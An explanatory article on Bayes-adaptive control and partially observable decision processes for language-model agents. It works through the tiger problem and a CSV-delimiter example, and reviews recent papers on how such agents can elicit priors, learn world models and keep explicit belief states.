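# Bayes-adaptive control and information seeking in language-model agents that see only part of their environment

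## Beliefs, hidden states and the value of finding out

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly outputs an action and receives the result as text. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) lists coding, customer service, research and robotics among the uses of such agents. In most of this work, the agent can't see some fact that determines whether an action succeeds. A coding agent may not know which library version the server runs. A booking agent may have to guess whether the customer cares more about price or arrival time. The agent can act on its best guess, or it can take an extra step to find out, such as opening a file or asking the user.

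Bayes-adaptive control is the theory of how an agent should act while it is still learning the rules of its environment. The agent keeps a probability distribution over everything hidden and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, including the later reward that better knowledge will make possible. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. Researchers still use it to design and evaluate language-model agents because it defines what an ideal agent would do.

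### When the agent sees everything

The simplest model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The name refers to the Markov property: the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so earlier history adds nothing. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy earns the highest expected sum of rewards, either over a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or over an endless run in which a reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ as much, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The best total achievable from state $s$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

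$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the average worth of wherever it leads.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies this framework to language-model agents. The states are web pages, tool outputs and text descriptions, and the actions are clicks, tool calls and written replies. The paper defines the state as whatever part of the environment the agent can access. This definition is convenient but fails whenever something off the page affects what happens next. For example, two copies of a web page can look identical even though the login session behind one has expired. The same click then works on one page and fails on the other, so the visible text no longer has the Markov property.

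### Hidden states and the belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as an MDP, but the agent cannot see the state directly. Instead, it receives an observation $o$ after each action. The observation model $O(o\mid s',a)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ if action $a$ led to state $s'$.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce the problem with a robot in an office building. Its sensor readings may indicate that it is almost certainly in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance of the fifth. Storing only the most likely floor would discard the probabilities the robot needs to decide whether to stop and read a sign. So the agent stores a belief, $b(s)$, which is the probability of each state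 given everything observed so far.

Updating the belief takes two steps, which Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write out separately. The agent first predicts where its action has taken the environment:

$$\bar b(s')=\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

It then corrects the prediction by how well each state explains the observation, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

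$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''}O(o\mid s'',a)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both steps, prediction and correction. Four cells lie in a row from west to east, and the third is the goal. The agent can recognize the goal when it stands there, but the other three cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move into a wall leaves the agent in place. At the start, each of the three ordinary cells has probability 1/3, and the agent moves east. Prediction gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four cells. The agent then fails to see the goal, so correction sets the third cell's probability to 0 and rescales the others to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the agent assigns probability 0.74 to the last cell.

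Without the prediction step, the belief would have stayed at 1/3 for each ordinary cell, because "no goal here" fits all three equally well. This step is easy to leave out, as Chattopadhayay and Halder report that they did in the algorithm from an earlier version of their paper. Leaving it out gives a wrong belief whenever actions change the state.

An agent with a correct model can act optimally using only its belief, without keeping the history. The future depends on the past only through the present state, and a correctly computed belief contains everything the history implies about that state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. If the agent's observation model is wrong, however, the history may contain signs of the error that are missing from the belief.

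Kaelbling and colleagues use this to turn a POMDP back into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs:

$$V^*(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. The equation has no special category for actions that gather information. Asking for directions delays the robot, and driving into a wall teaches it that the corridor is a dead end. Every action changes the world a little and the belief a little, and one number covers both effects.

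Language-model agents usually choose actions based on the history of past actions and observations. In Chattopadhayay and Halder's formalization, a program writes this history out as text, the model continues the text, and a parser reads an action from the continuation. Since the belief is a function of the history, the text in principle contains all the information in the belief, but whether a given model extracts it has to be tested.

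### The tiger problem

The standard worked example has a tiger behind one of two closed doors and a reward behind the other, with each arrangement equally likely. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which takes away 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door. Kaelbling and two colleagues made the puzzle well known, though the R-universe manual for a POMDP software package traces it to a 1994 paper by the same three people.

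Opening a door at once is worth $0.5\times10-0.5\times100=-45$. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. The belief in "left" rises to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is now worth $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$. That is far better than −45 and still a losing bet. A second report of "left" raises the belief to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx0.97$$

and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7.

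| Lead of one side, in reports | Belief that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The table needs only the lead, meaning how many more reports favor one side than the other, because each report multiplies the odds of the side it points to by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and opposite reports cancel. An agent that has heard left, right, left, left holds the same belief as one that has heard left, left, and should do the same thing next, because the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history of reports. Listening does not move the tiger, so the update needs no prediction step between reports.

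Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the optimal policy for the endless, discounted version of the game is to keep listening until one side leads by two reports. If the game ended with the first open door, waiting for a lead of three would be better: it averages about 5.2 points after subtracting the penalties for listening, compared with about 4.0 for a lead of two. But the game restarts, and waiting for a lead of three takes about 5.2 moves per round instead of 3.7, so the agent earns less per move. How much an agent should find out therefore depends on what else it could do with the time, and also on how reliable its observations are. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the optimal policy waited for a lead of five.

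The first report never justifies opening a door by itself. It is worth getting only because a second report, combined with it, can justify opening one, so an agent that looks only one observation ahead could undervalue it.

Kaelbling and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of remaining steps, the optimal value is a convex function of the belief. It is high near certainty, where the agent can pick an action that suits the state, and low in the middle. Listening can help because a report moves the belief one way or the other, and on a convex curve the average of the two new values is at least as high as the old one. The expected improvement is the value of information, and the agent should make an observation only when this exceeds the reward it gives up to do so. Expected information gain instead measures how much uncertainty an observation removes, whether or not any decision changes.

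### When the rules themselves are unknown

The agent in front of the two doors knows exactly the reliability of its hearing and the payoff of each door. An agent that starts work in an unfamiliar code repository, however, may not know what the build command does or how often the tests fail at random.

The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) handles unknown transition rules by including the agent's beliefs about them in the state. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of the transition function. The agent starts with a prior $b_0(\theta)$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after every transition it sees. The BAMDP's state is the pair $(s,b)$ of physical state and belief, called a hyperstate. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game on a track of unknown slipperiness. The hyperstate holds the car's position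 and speed along with a distribution over how slippery the track is. A good player starts by driving and braking to test the track, even though this slows the first lap.

The probability of the next physical state is an average over all the rules still in play, and the belief then changes by a fixed calculation. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equations as

$$P(s'\mid s,b,a)=\int b(\theta)\,T(s'\mid s,a;\theta)\,d\theta$$

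$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,V^*(s',b')\Big]$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen the move from $s$ to $s'$. A policy that attains this maximum is Bayes-optimal. When states and actions are few, the belief can be as simple as a table of counts, as in *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012): for each state and action, how often each outcome has followed.

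The important feature of the second equation is that $b'$ appears inside the future value. Suppose an agent has two search tools. Long use has shown that the old one finds the right document 52% of the time. The new one has no record, and the agent's prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so its expected rate is 50%. With one search left, the agent should use the old tool. With two left, it should try the new one first. If the new tool succeeds, its expected rate rises to 2/3 and the agent uses it again. If it fails, the rate drops to 1/3 and the agent goes back to the old one. Trying the new tool first therefore yields

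$$0.5+0.5\times0.667+0.5\times0.52\approx1.09$$

successes, against 1.04 from using the old tool twice. Nobody told the agent to be curious. The case for exploring came entirely out of expected successes, and it vanishes when too little time remains to use what the agent learns.

*EUBRL* (2025) describes a common shortcut, the "mean MDP", which plans as if the current belief would never change. Planning this way leaves out the benefit of learning. With the numbers above, the agent would compare 0.52 with 0.50 and never try the new tool, however many searches remained.

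Many practical systems add a bonus to the reward for visiting unfamiliar situations. A Bayes-optimal agent needs no such bonus. As Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) explain in *VariBAD*, it reduces its uncertainty only insofar as doing so raises the expected return within the horizon. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, include a bonus in their definition of the BAMDP and note that this departs from the usual one. They warn that a persistent bonus changes the task and can pull the policy away from the behavior that the real reward favors. Their bonus shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of the dynamics. Bonuses are best understood as aids for agents that cannot compute the value of learning directly, which includes almost all agents in practice.

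"Optimal" here means optimal under the prior. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) observe in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that a Bayes-optimal agent can never be expected to beat one that knows the true rules from the start. But it can catch up quickly. Zintgraf and colleagues use a grid in which the goal is in an unknown cell and the agent gets several attempts of 15 steps each. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible goal cells without doubling back, and from its second attempt on it does as well as an agent that knew the goal's position from the start. An agent with a poor prior may not catch up, and one that gives the true rules zero probability will never learn them.

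### A BAMDP is a kind of POMDP

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2016) connects the two models by treating the unknown parameters as a part of the state that the agent cannot see. The full state is then $(s,\theta)$, where $s$ is visible and $\theta$ is hidden, and the belief over $\theta$ is an ordinary POMDP belief. Unlike the hidden state of a general POMDP, which may change, $\theta$ stays fixed for the whole task. The prediction step therefore leaves the belief over $\theta$ unchanged, and only the correction step, which uses the observations, updates it.

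In a single round of the tiger problem, we can call the tiger's position a hidden state or say that the agent doesn't know the rule for which door gives the reward, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

Language-model agents usually face both kinds of ignorance at once. *Align While Search* (2025) models both in two household simulators, ALFWorld and VirtualHome. The agent sees only part of the house at each step, which makes the task a POMDP. The layout of the objects is an unknown parameter that the agent has to infer from the places it has already searched, which makes the POMDP Bayes-adaptive.

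### Where the ideas came from

Control engineers were the first to study the problem. Around 1960, Feldbaum studied what he called dual control, in which a controller must use the same signals to steer a system and learn its properties. Liu and colleagues credit the Bayes-adaptive formulation to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959, and Zintgraf and colleagues also cite Martin's work of 1967. The current name appears in the subtitle of Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning*. POMDPs developed in operations research, and the 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues did much to connect them with planning in artificial intelligence. The definitions have changed little since then. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still builds its agent on hyperstates and the Bayes-optimal policy.

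### Why exact answers are out of reach

A complete plan for a POMDP is a tree that specifies an action, then a branch for each possible observation. The tiger problem has three actions and two possible observations, so a two-step plan contains three decisions and there are $3^3=27$ such plans. There are $3^{15}$ four-step plans, about 14 million, and roughly $6\times10^{14}$ five-step plans. Only five of the 27 two-step plans are best for any belief, and good algorithms avoid building the others. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues found their exact method impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, and they turned to approximation for a navigation problem with 89 states. Later approximate solvers handle much larger problems, but the difficulty of exact solution is inherent in the problem. Chattopadhayay and Halder cite formal results that exact solution is PSPACE-hard for a finite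 horizon, which means no efficient general method is known, and undecidable for an infinite one, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

BAMDPs are usually harder to solve. Even a tiny environment has infinitely many hyperstates, because the counts in the belief can grow without limit. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* points out that one can still solve such a problem exactly for a finite horizon from a given starting point by working through every possible future. But with four actions and ten possible next states, ten steps give $40^{10}$ futures, about $10^{16}$. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (1996), Duff and Barto called the required computation "prohibitive".

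A famous exception is the bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs, much like the two search tools, and nothing else changes. Gittins proved in 1979 that when the run is endless and future rewards are discounted, the agent can act optimally by computing an index for each option separately and always choosing the option with the highest index. This avoids a joint calculation that grows exponentially with the number of options. When actions also move the agent from one state to another, this method generally fails, so designers use approximate planners or posterior sampling, which acts on one hypothesis drawn from the belief.

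Zintgraf and colleagues name two obstacles besides planning. The belief update is often intractable because it requires a sum over every possible set of rules, and the designer typically does not know how to write the unknown rules as parameters. For a language-model agent, the second obstacle arises before any computation. A code repository or a customer's request does not come with a list of what might be hidden in it, so a person or a model has to propose that list before the agent can form beliefs about it.

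## Writing an agent's task as a decision problem with hidden variables

A comma-separated values (CSV) file stores a table as plain text, with one row per line and a delimiter between values. Despite the name, the delimiter is often a semicolon or a tab. Suppose a coding agent has to find which customer in a CSV file placed the largest order, and it knows only the file's name. If it assumes the wrong delimiter, it will misread the table. The first step in modeling this task is to choose the hidden variables.

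### What counts as hidden

Some hidden variables change while the agent works. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a company's digital workspace. The state is the whole workspace, which may include millions of documents, service settings and logs, but the agent sees only the response to each tool call. The agent's actions change the workspace, so updating the belief requires the prediction step at every turn. Nobody can keep probabilities over all those documents, so the modeler has to pick the few facts that matter for the task.

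The delimiter is easier to handle because it does not change, so the agent needs only the correction step. It corresponds to the unknown parameter $\theta$ in a BAMDP.

The user's goal can be hidden too. "Largest order" might mean the most money or the most items, and printing the file will not show which one the user meant. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) separates such task attributes from the physical state of the world because different observations provide evidence about each. The agent should use instructions to update its beliefs about the task, and tool feedback, which is sometimes incomplete, to learn what happened in the world.

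A fourth option is to treat the correct answer as the hidden variable. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with candidate answers to math problems. A language model can generate such hypotheses with little compute, but a hypothesis like "the answer is customer 4417" predicts nothing about the first line of the file, so it doesn't help the agent decide whether to read that line.

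A model can also combine several hidden variables. In *Align While Search*, the agent has to find an object without knowing its location or the type of household, which makes some locations more likely than others. The paper simplifies the problem by assuming that the house stays the same during a search, so only the agent's belief changes. This is reasonable as long as nobody else moves things.

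As a rule of thumb, a variable is worth including if its value changes the best action and some available observation depends on it. The CSV example simplifies the file-reading task in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), which also hides the quotation character and the number of lines to skip.

### The CSV example in full

The probabilities and costs below are illustrative.

| Part of the model | In the example |
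|---|---|
| Hidden state | The delimiter, which never changes |
| Visible state | Everything printed so far, including any loaded table |
| Prior | Comma 0.67, semicolon 0.23, tab 0.10 |
| Actions | Print the first line; run the loader with a chosen delimiter; answer |
| Observations | The delimiter that the first line suggests; a clean or a broken table |
| Reward | 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.02 for each print and 0.10 for each loader run |

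The observation model has two parts. The first line suggests the true delimiter with probability 0.90 and each of the other two with probability 0.05, since a heading such as "Price, EUR" contains a comma even when the delimiter is something else. The loader returns a clean table if the agent chose the true delimiter and a broken one otherwise. The agent can answer correctly only from a clean table, and answering ends the task.

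Suppose the agent prints the first line and it suggests a semicolon. The belief in "semicolon" becomes

$$\frac{0.90\times0.23}{0.05\times0.67+0.90\times0.23+0.05\times0.10}\approx0.84$$

while "comma" falls to 0.14 and "tab" to 0.02. Printing the line again would add nothing, because the same line would come back. In the tiger problem, by contrast, every new report is fresh evidence. An agent that counted the second print as independent evidence would become far too confident.

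### Treating the text so far as the state

Most language-model agents choose their actions based on the transcript, which is fully visible. Treating the transcript as the state makes the task look like an ordinary MDP with no hidden variables.

This can be harmless, because the transcript holds the full history, which *Agent-BRACE* (2026) treats as equivalent to the belief for choosing actions. The next transcript is the current one plus an action and an observation. If $h$ is the history and $b_h$ the belief it implies, the observation has probability

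$$P(o\mid h,a)=\sum_{s'}O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b_h(s)$$

The transition probabilities still contain the uncertainty. At the start of the CSV task, for instance, a print suggests a semicolon with probability 0.25. But the model no longer includes the delimiter as a variable, so nobody can check the agent's belief about it or calculate how much a print would reveal about it.

The more serious mistake is to then treat the rules as known. Zhang and colleagues analyze a reasoning model whose state is the prompt plus its reasoning so far, and each action appends the next step. They prove that if the rewards are also known, a deterministic policy that never backtracks is optimal, since a wrong attempt followed by a correction only uses up tokens. A policy can reach this optimum by memorizing the training answers, and nothing in this setup rewards gathering information on a new problem.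 For the coding agent, the equivalent would be to memorize each training file's delimiter and never learn to inspect a file to find it.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, had shown the same thing without language models. Their agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it guesses correctly, losing a point for each wrong guess. The picture determines the label, so formally nothing is hidden. They trained the agent with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On a new picture, the agent either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. A variant that tried the labels in order of confidence did better on new pictures, although both had performed equally well in training.

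A BAMDP becomes a POMDP when the rules in force are treated as a hidden part of the state. A language-model agent can keep its transcript as the visible part, provided the decision model also includes the fact the transcript doesn't settle.

### Where the probabilities come from

For small tasks, a designer can write the prior and the observation model by hand, but may overlook something. In the CSV example, the designer assumed that a wrong delimiter always gives a broken table. But many European files separate values with semicolons and write prices as "3,50". A loader set to commas may split such a file into several columns, and the result can look like a valid table.

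Probabilities can also be estimated from past data. Ding and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict a file's format from its name, and it was right 67% of the time. This was close to the best possible accuracy, because they had drawn the formats at random and the most likely format had a probability of about 67% on average. Simple tables of counts do worse when cases rarely repeat. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that such tables failed to generalize because many of the tasks had vastly more starting states than training examples.

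When there are no past data, the designer can ask a language model. It may well know, for example, that a name like "umsatz_2026.csv" suggests a German spreadsheet and therefore a semicolon. Its stated uncertainty is less useful. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate population statistics with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the truth only 9–44% of the time. Larger models did better (42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5), but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. Rescaling the intervals using questions with known answers brought coverage close to 95% for most models. On trivia questions, Ding and colleagues fitted a correction curve to past answers, which reduced the average gap between Qwen3-8B's stated confidence and its accuracy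 from 0.618 to 0.029. Both corrections require past questions of the same kind, so the designer still needs data.

Asking a language model for a prior repeatedly does not help much. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly each feature in a small data set should affect the outcome, then used the replies as a prior for a regression. Averaging 20 replies from the Gemini model was no more accurate than using one, because the errors of different replies had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. A designer who treats 20 replies as 20 independent experts will get a prior concentrated on wrong values. On 18 further problems, the elicited prior improved predictions on six and worsened them on four. It did less harm when the data were used to set how strongly the prior influenced the fit. An agent can do something similar by using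 a weighted mixture of the language model's prior and a flat one.

These experiments tested estimates of quantities, so their results may not apply to probabilities over a short list of file formats. Still, there is little reason to assume that a stated probability of 0.67 is accurate.

### Models written as programs

A language model can also write the whole decision problem as code. In POMDP Coder, a system by Curtis and colleagues, the language model receives ten human demonstrations and a definition of the possible states, actions and observations. It then writes four short programs, one each for the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the reward. For the tiger problem, the observation program needs only a few lines to report the correct side with probability 0.85 and the wrong side otherwise.

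The system then measures the share of the recorded data to which each program gives nonzero probability, and sends the failures back to the language model for repair. A conventional planner uses the finished programs to choose actions. On the tiger problem, a rock-sampling problem and five grid worlds, this method matched or beat every baseline, including asking the language model directly for each action.

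However, the check is weak. A tiger program in which hearing is 65% reliable makes exactly the same reports possible as one in which it is 85% reliable, so both pass, even though the difference changes how long the agent should listen before it opens a door. POMDP Coder also needs to see the hidden states after each episode. This is realistic when the hidden state is a delimiter, which the agent usually knows by the end, but much less realistic when it is a user's wishes.

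Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, removed the second requirement. Their system, Pinductor, never sees a hidden state. It samples possible states from the program, runs them forward under the recorded actions, and scores the program by how well the predicted observations match the real ones. The observation programs usually make a single definite prediction, so one small mistake would give the real data zero probability. Pinductor therefore softens them:

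$$O(o\mid s',a)\propto\exp\!\big(-d(\hat o,o)/\kappa\big)$$

Here $\hat o$ is the program's prediction, $d$ is a hand-written measure of its distance from the real observation $o$, and $\kappa$ sets the tolerance for near misses.

With Qwen 3.6 Plus writing the code, Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder on five grid worlds and on easy MineSweeper, where their mean rewards were 0.68 and 0.72 respectively. In a block-stacking game, Pinductor won 60% of episodes and POMDP Coder won all of them. Six and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the rule for how the gripper behaves at the edge of the row. The demonstrations did not settle this rule, and later play did not reliably correct the program's guess.

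Repair mattered more than the first draft. On a grid world with lava, the agent won 8% of episodes with a model from a single request and 83% with the full process. The drafts also varied widely. When Six and colleagues sent the same request 50 times, only 36% of the replies contained an exactly correct model of the block game. A person still had to list the variables that make up a state, so the language model filled in how the world works but did not decide what could be hidden.

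### When the form of the model is uncertain

Sometimes the designer does not even know what kind of rule to write down. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, handles this with three levels of hidden variable: the structure of the model $m$, its numerical parameters $\theta$, and the path of the hidden state over time. A language model proposes structures in the form of equations. Numerical software then weighs each one against the data $\mathcal D$:

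$$p(m\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(m)\int p(\mathcal D\mid m,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid m)\,d\theta$$

The integral averages the fit over all parameter values that the prior allows. A flexible equation that fits well at only a few of its parameter values therefore scores lower than a simple one that fits well at most of its own.

Murphy tested the August 2026 system with GPT-5.6 Luna. In a chemistry benchmark, the agent must find the law that gives a reaction's speed from seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. It starts with three measurements, nine textbook laws and up to 12 laws proposed by the language model, and then chooses 22 more experiments. When the best law predicts too poorly, the agent requests six new ones from the language model. In one run this happened after 6 and after 15 measurements, and the error fell sharply once a law from the second batch became the best. Overall, the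 agent needed fewer experiments than a rival system and than GPT-5.6 Luna predicting directly from the data. In one example, however, after 15 measurements it had settled on a law that levels off when the true one keeps rising, and its error was 0.115 against the rival's 0.018.

The choice of model structure can greatly affect prediction error. For one simulated neuron, models with random fluctuations in the hidden state had an error of 0.38 after ten experiments, compared with 7.41 for models without them.

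In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system they built in October 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5. They tested which parts of the job the language model should do. In 217 runs, the model received 20 observations and 12 candidate equations, which always included the true one. The table gives the prediction error relative to direct prediction.

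| Who chooses the equation | Who fits its parameters | Relative error | Chose the true equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Opus 5.5 predicts directly) | Nobody | 1.00 | – |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 79.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Numerical software | 0.37 | 79.3% |
| Numerical software | Numerical software | 0.21 | 84.8% |

Numerical fitting has strong support because it cut the error substantially even when the choice of equation stayed the same. The evidence for numerical selection is more mixed, since it raised the share of correct choices from 18.5% to 63.0% on one benchmark but lowered it from 90.0% to 78.6% on another.

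### When the truth is missing from the list

Both systems repeatedly request new equations because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses already on the list. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) calls an agent's set of models misspecified when the true process lies outside it and no model in the set comes arbitrarily close. The agent then learns the wrong model that fits best and acts rationally given that model.

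One might hope that the belief would stay spread out as a warning. It usually does the opposite. Suppose a coding agent considers two hypotheses about an unreliable test, that it fails 10% of the time or 50% of the time, and the truth is 30%. After 100 runs with 30 failures, the evidence favors 50% over 10% by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^{30}\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{70}\approx1260$$

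The agent is almost certain of something false, and more runs will make it more certain. In the long run, its belief concentrates on the hypothesis that gives the data the highest average log-probability, even if that hypothesis fits the data poorly. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) describes a case where the agent's belief in the wrong state reaches probability one because it misreads the most common signal.

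Every hypothesis predicts the data poorly, which is a sign of trouble. At a 50% failure rate, seeing 30 or fewer failures in 100 runs has a probability of about 1 in 25,000, and at a 10% rate, seeing 30 or more is even less likely. This poor fit does not show in the belief, because Bayes' rule rescales the hypotheses' probabilities to sum to 1.

The same thing can happen with the CSV file. Suppose it uses a vertical bar, and the agent goes straight to the loader. Commas fail, then semicolons fail, and the belief in "tab" is now exactly 1. When tabs fail too, every hypothesis has probability zero and the update breaks down, so the problem is obvious. It can be harder to notice if the observation model gives the right delimiter a 5% chance of failing because of a stray quotation mark. After all three attempts fail, the belief is back to exactly 0.67, 0.23 and 0.10, as though the agent had tried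 nothing. The only sign of the problem is the denominator of Bayes' rule, the combined probability of those three results under the model, which is 0.05. So an agent should record how probable its observations were, along with its belief.

One remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "some other delimiter", under which all three loads fail. If its prior probability is 0.05, its probability rises to 0.51 after the three broken tables. The hypothesis doesn't specify which delimiter to try next, but it makes looking at the file or asking the user worthwhile.

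The other remedy is to regenerate the list. The agent can show a language model the first line and the failed attempts and ask what else would explain them. Including such details helps. When Yuh and colleagues told Opus 5.5 how probable each equation was and where its predictions went wrong, the final error was lower than when they gave it neither. In one run, the true equation entered the list only at the ninth observation.

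A hypothesis written to explain the existing data will fit them, so the next observation is a fairer test. Discarded hypotheses may also be worth retesting. Murphy notes that trimming the list can remove a model that would have become useful later. Yuh and colleagues let the language model bring back up to two discarded equations every fifth round, and each is then compared with the other candidates again on all the data.

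## Ways to store and update the agent's belief

An agent with a list of hypotheses needs a way to store and update their probabilities. Most language-model agents keep only the transcript and infer the current situation from it again at every step. An agent can instead store the probabilities explicitly, update them after each observation, and consult them before each action.

To update its belief about the CSV file's separator, the agent must judge how likely a result is under each possible separator. Suppose it loads the file with commas as the separator and gets a table with a single column. This result is unlikely if the file uses commas, though a stray quotation mark could cause it. It is likely but not certain if the file uses semicolons or tabs, because the commas in prices such as "3,50" may split some rows in two.

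| Delimiter | Old belief | Probability of a single column | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.0335 | 0.10 |
| Semicolon | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.2070 | 0.63 |
| Tab | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.27 |

The products add up to 0.3305, and dividing each by this sum gives the new belief. The single column is equally likely under semicolons and tabs, so the odds between them stay at 2.3 to 1.

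The arithmetic is easy, but filling in the third column and making sure the table includes the right hypothesis are hard. Researchers have built three main kinds of belief store, which handle these problems differently.

| Store | How an update works | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact filter | A program applies Bayes' rule to every possible state | Up to the square of the number of states | A complete list of states and a correct model of the environment |
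| Weighted hypotheses | A language model proposes hypotheses and a program weighs them | Model calls, plus a test of each hypothesis on the data | Proposals that come close to the truth, and a reliable way to score them |
| Summary in words | A language model rewrites a text | Usually one more model call, or a longer reply | A summary that keeps everything relevant |

### An exact filter outside the model

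The Belief-State Engine, which Chattopadhayay and Halder published in September 2026, is a Python program of under 400 lines that sits between the environment and the language model. After each action, it runs the prediction and correction steps and writes the updated belief into a fresh prompt, for example as a list of states with their probabilities. The language model receives only this belief and a fixed description of the task, not the log of past actions and observations. The program withholds the log because two histories can imply the same belief but differ as text, and a language model may react to the difference.

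This works well in the tiger problem. In the CSV task, however, the three probabilities alone don't record that the agent has already printed the first line, so it might use another step to print it again. The designer has to put such visible facts back into the prompt. If the model of the environment is wrong, the engine flags it only when an observation has zero probability under that model.

The prediction step takes up to $|S|^2$ multiplications for $|S|$ states. A network of six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened, has 64 states, so the step takes up to 4,096 multiplications. With 20 machines there are about a million states, and the step takes about a trillion multiplications unless most transitions are impossible.

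Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine with GPT-4o on 40 rounds of the tiger problem. They compared it with two other agents, one that saw only the latest report and one that kept its belief in words.

| Agent | Right door | Average return (95% interval) | Listens per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 32 of 40 | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) | 0 |
| Belief in words | 32 of 40 | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) | 0 |
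| Belief-State Engine | 38 of 40 | 3.06 (−4.41 to 8.24) | 1.45 |

Both comparison agents opened a door after a single report, so the engine did make GPT-4o wait longer. The gain in points is much less certain. The engine's interval includes zero, although the paper states that it does not. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same setup again for 25 rounds, the agent found the right door only 21 times and averaged −9.23. An agent that always waits for a lead of two reports is right about 97% of the time, so GPT-4o was probably still opening some doors too early.

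The abstract also lists six rivals for comparison, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of them. Neither read the full log, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the log helps. On the network of six machines, the average return was −2.80 for the agent with the engine, −5.40 for the agent that saw only the latest report, and 7.87 for the agent that kept its belief in words. The intervals overlapped too much for any of these differences to be reliable.

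#### Does an exact belief make the agent optimal?

According to the abstract, the combined agent "inherits the Bellman optimality guarantees of classical POMDP theory". But the theorem behind this claim shows only that if a language model acts solely on the exact belief, its behavior is a proper policy for the MDP whose states are beliefs. At least one such policy is optimal, but others perform badly. For example, a model that opens the left door whatever the belief satisfies the theorem and loses 45 points per round on average. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge later in the paper that the theorem does not assert that the language model is optimal.

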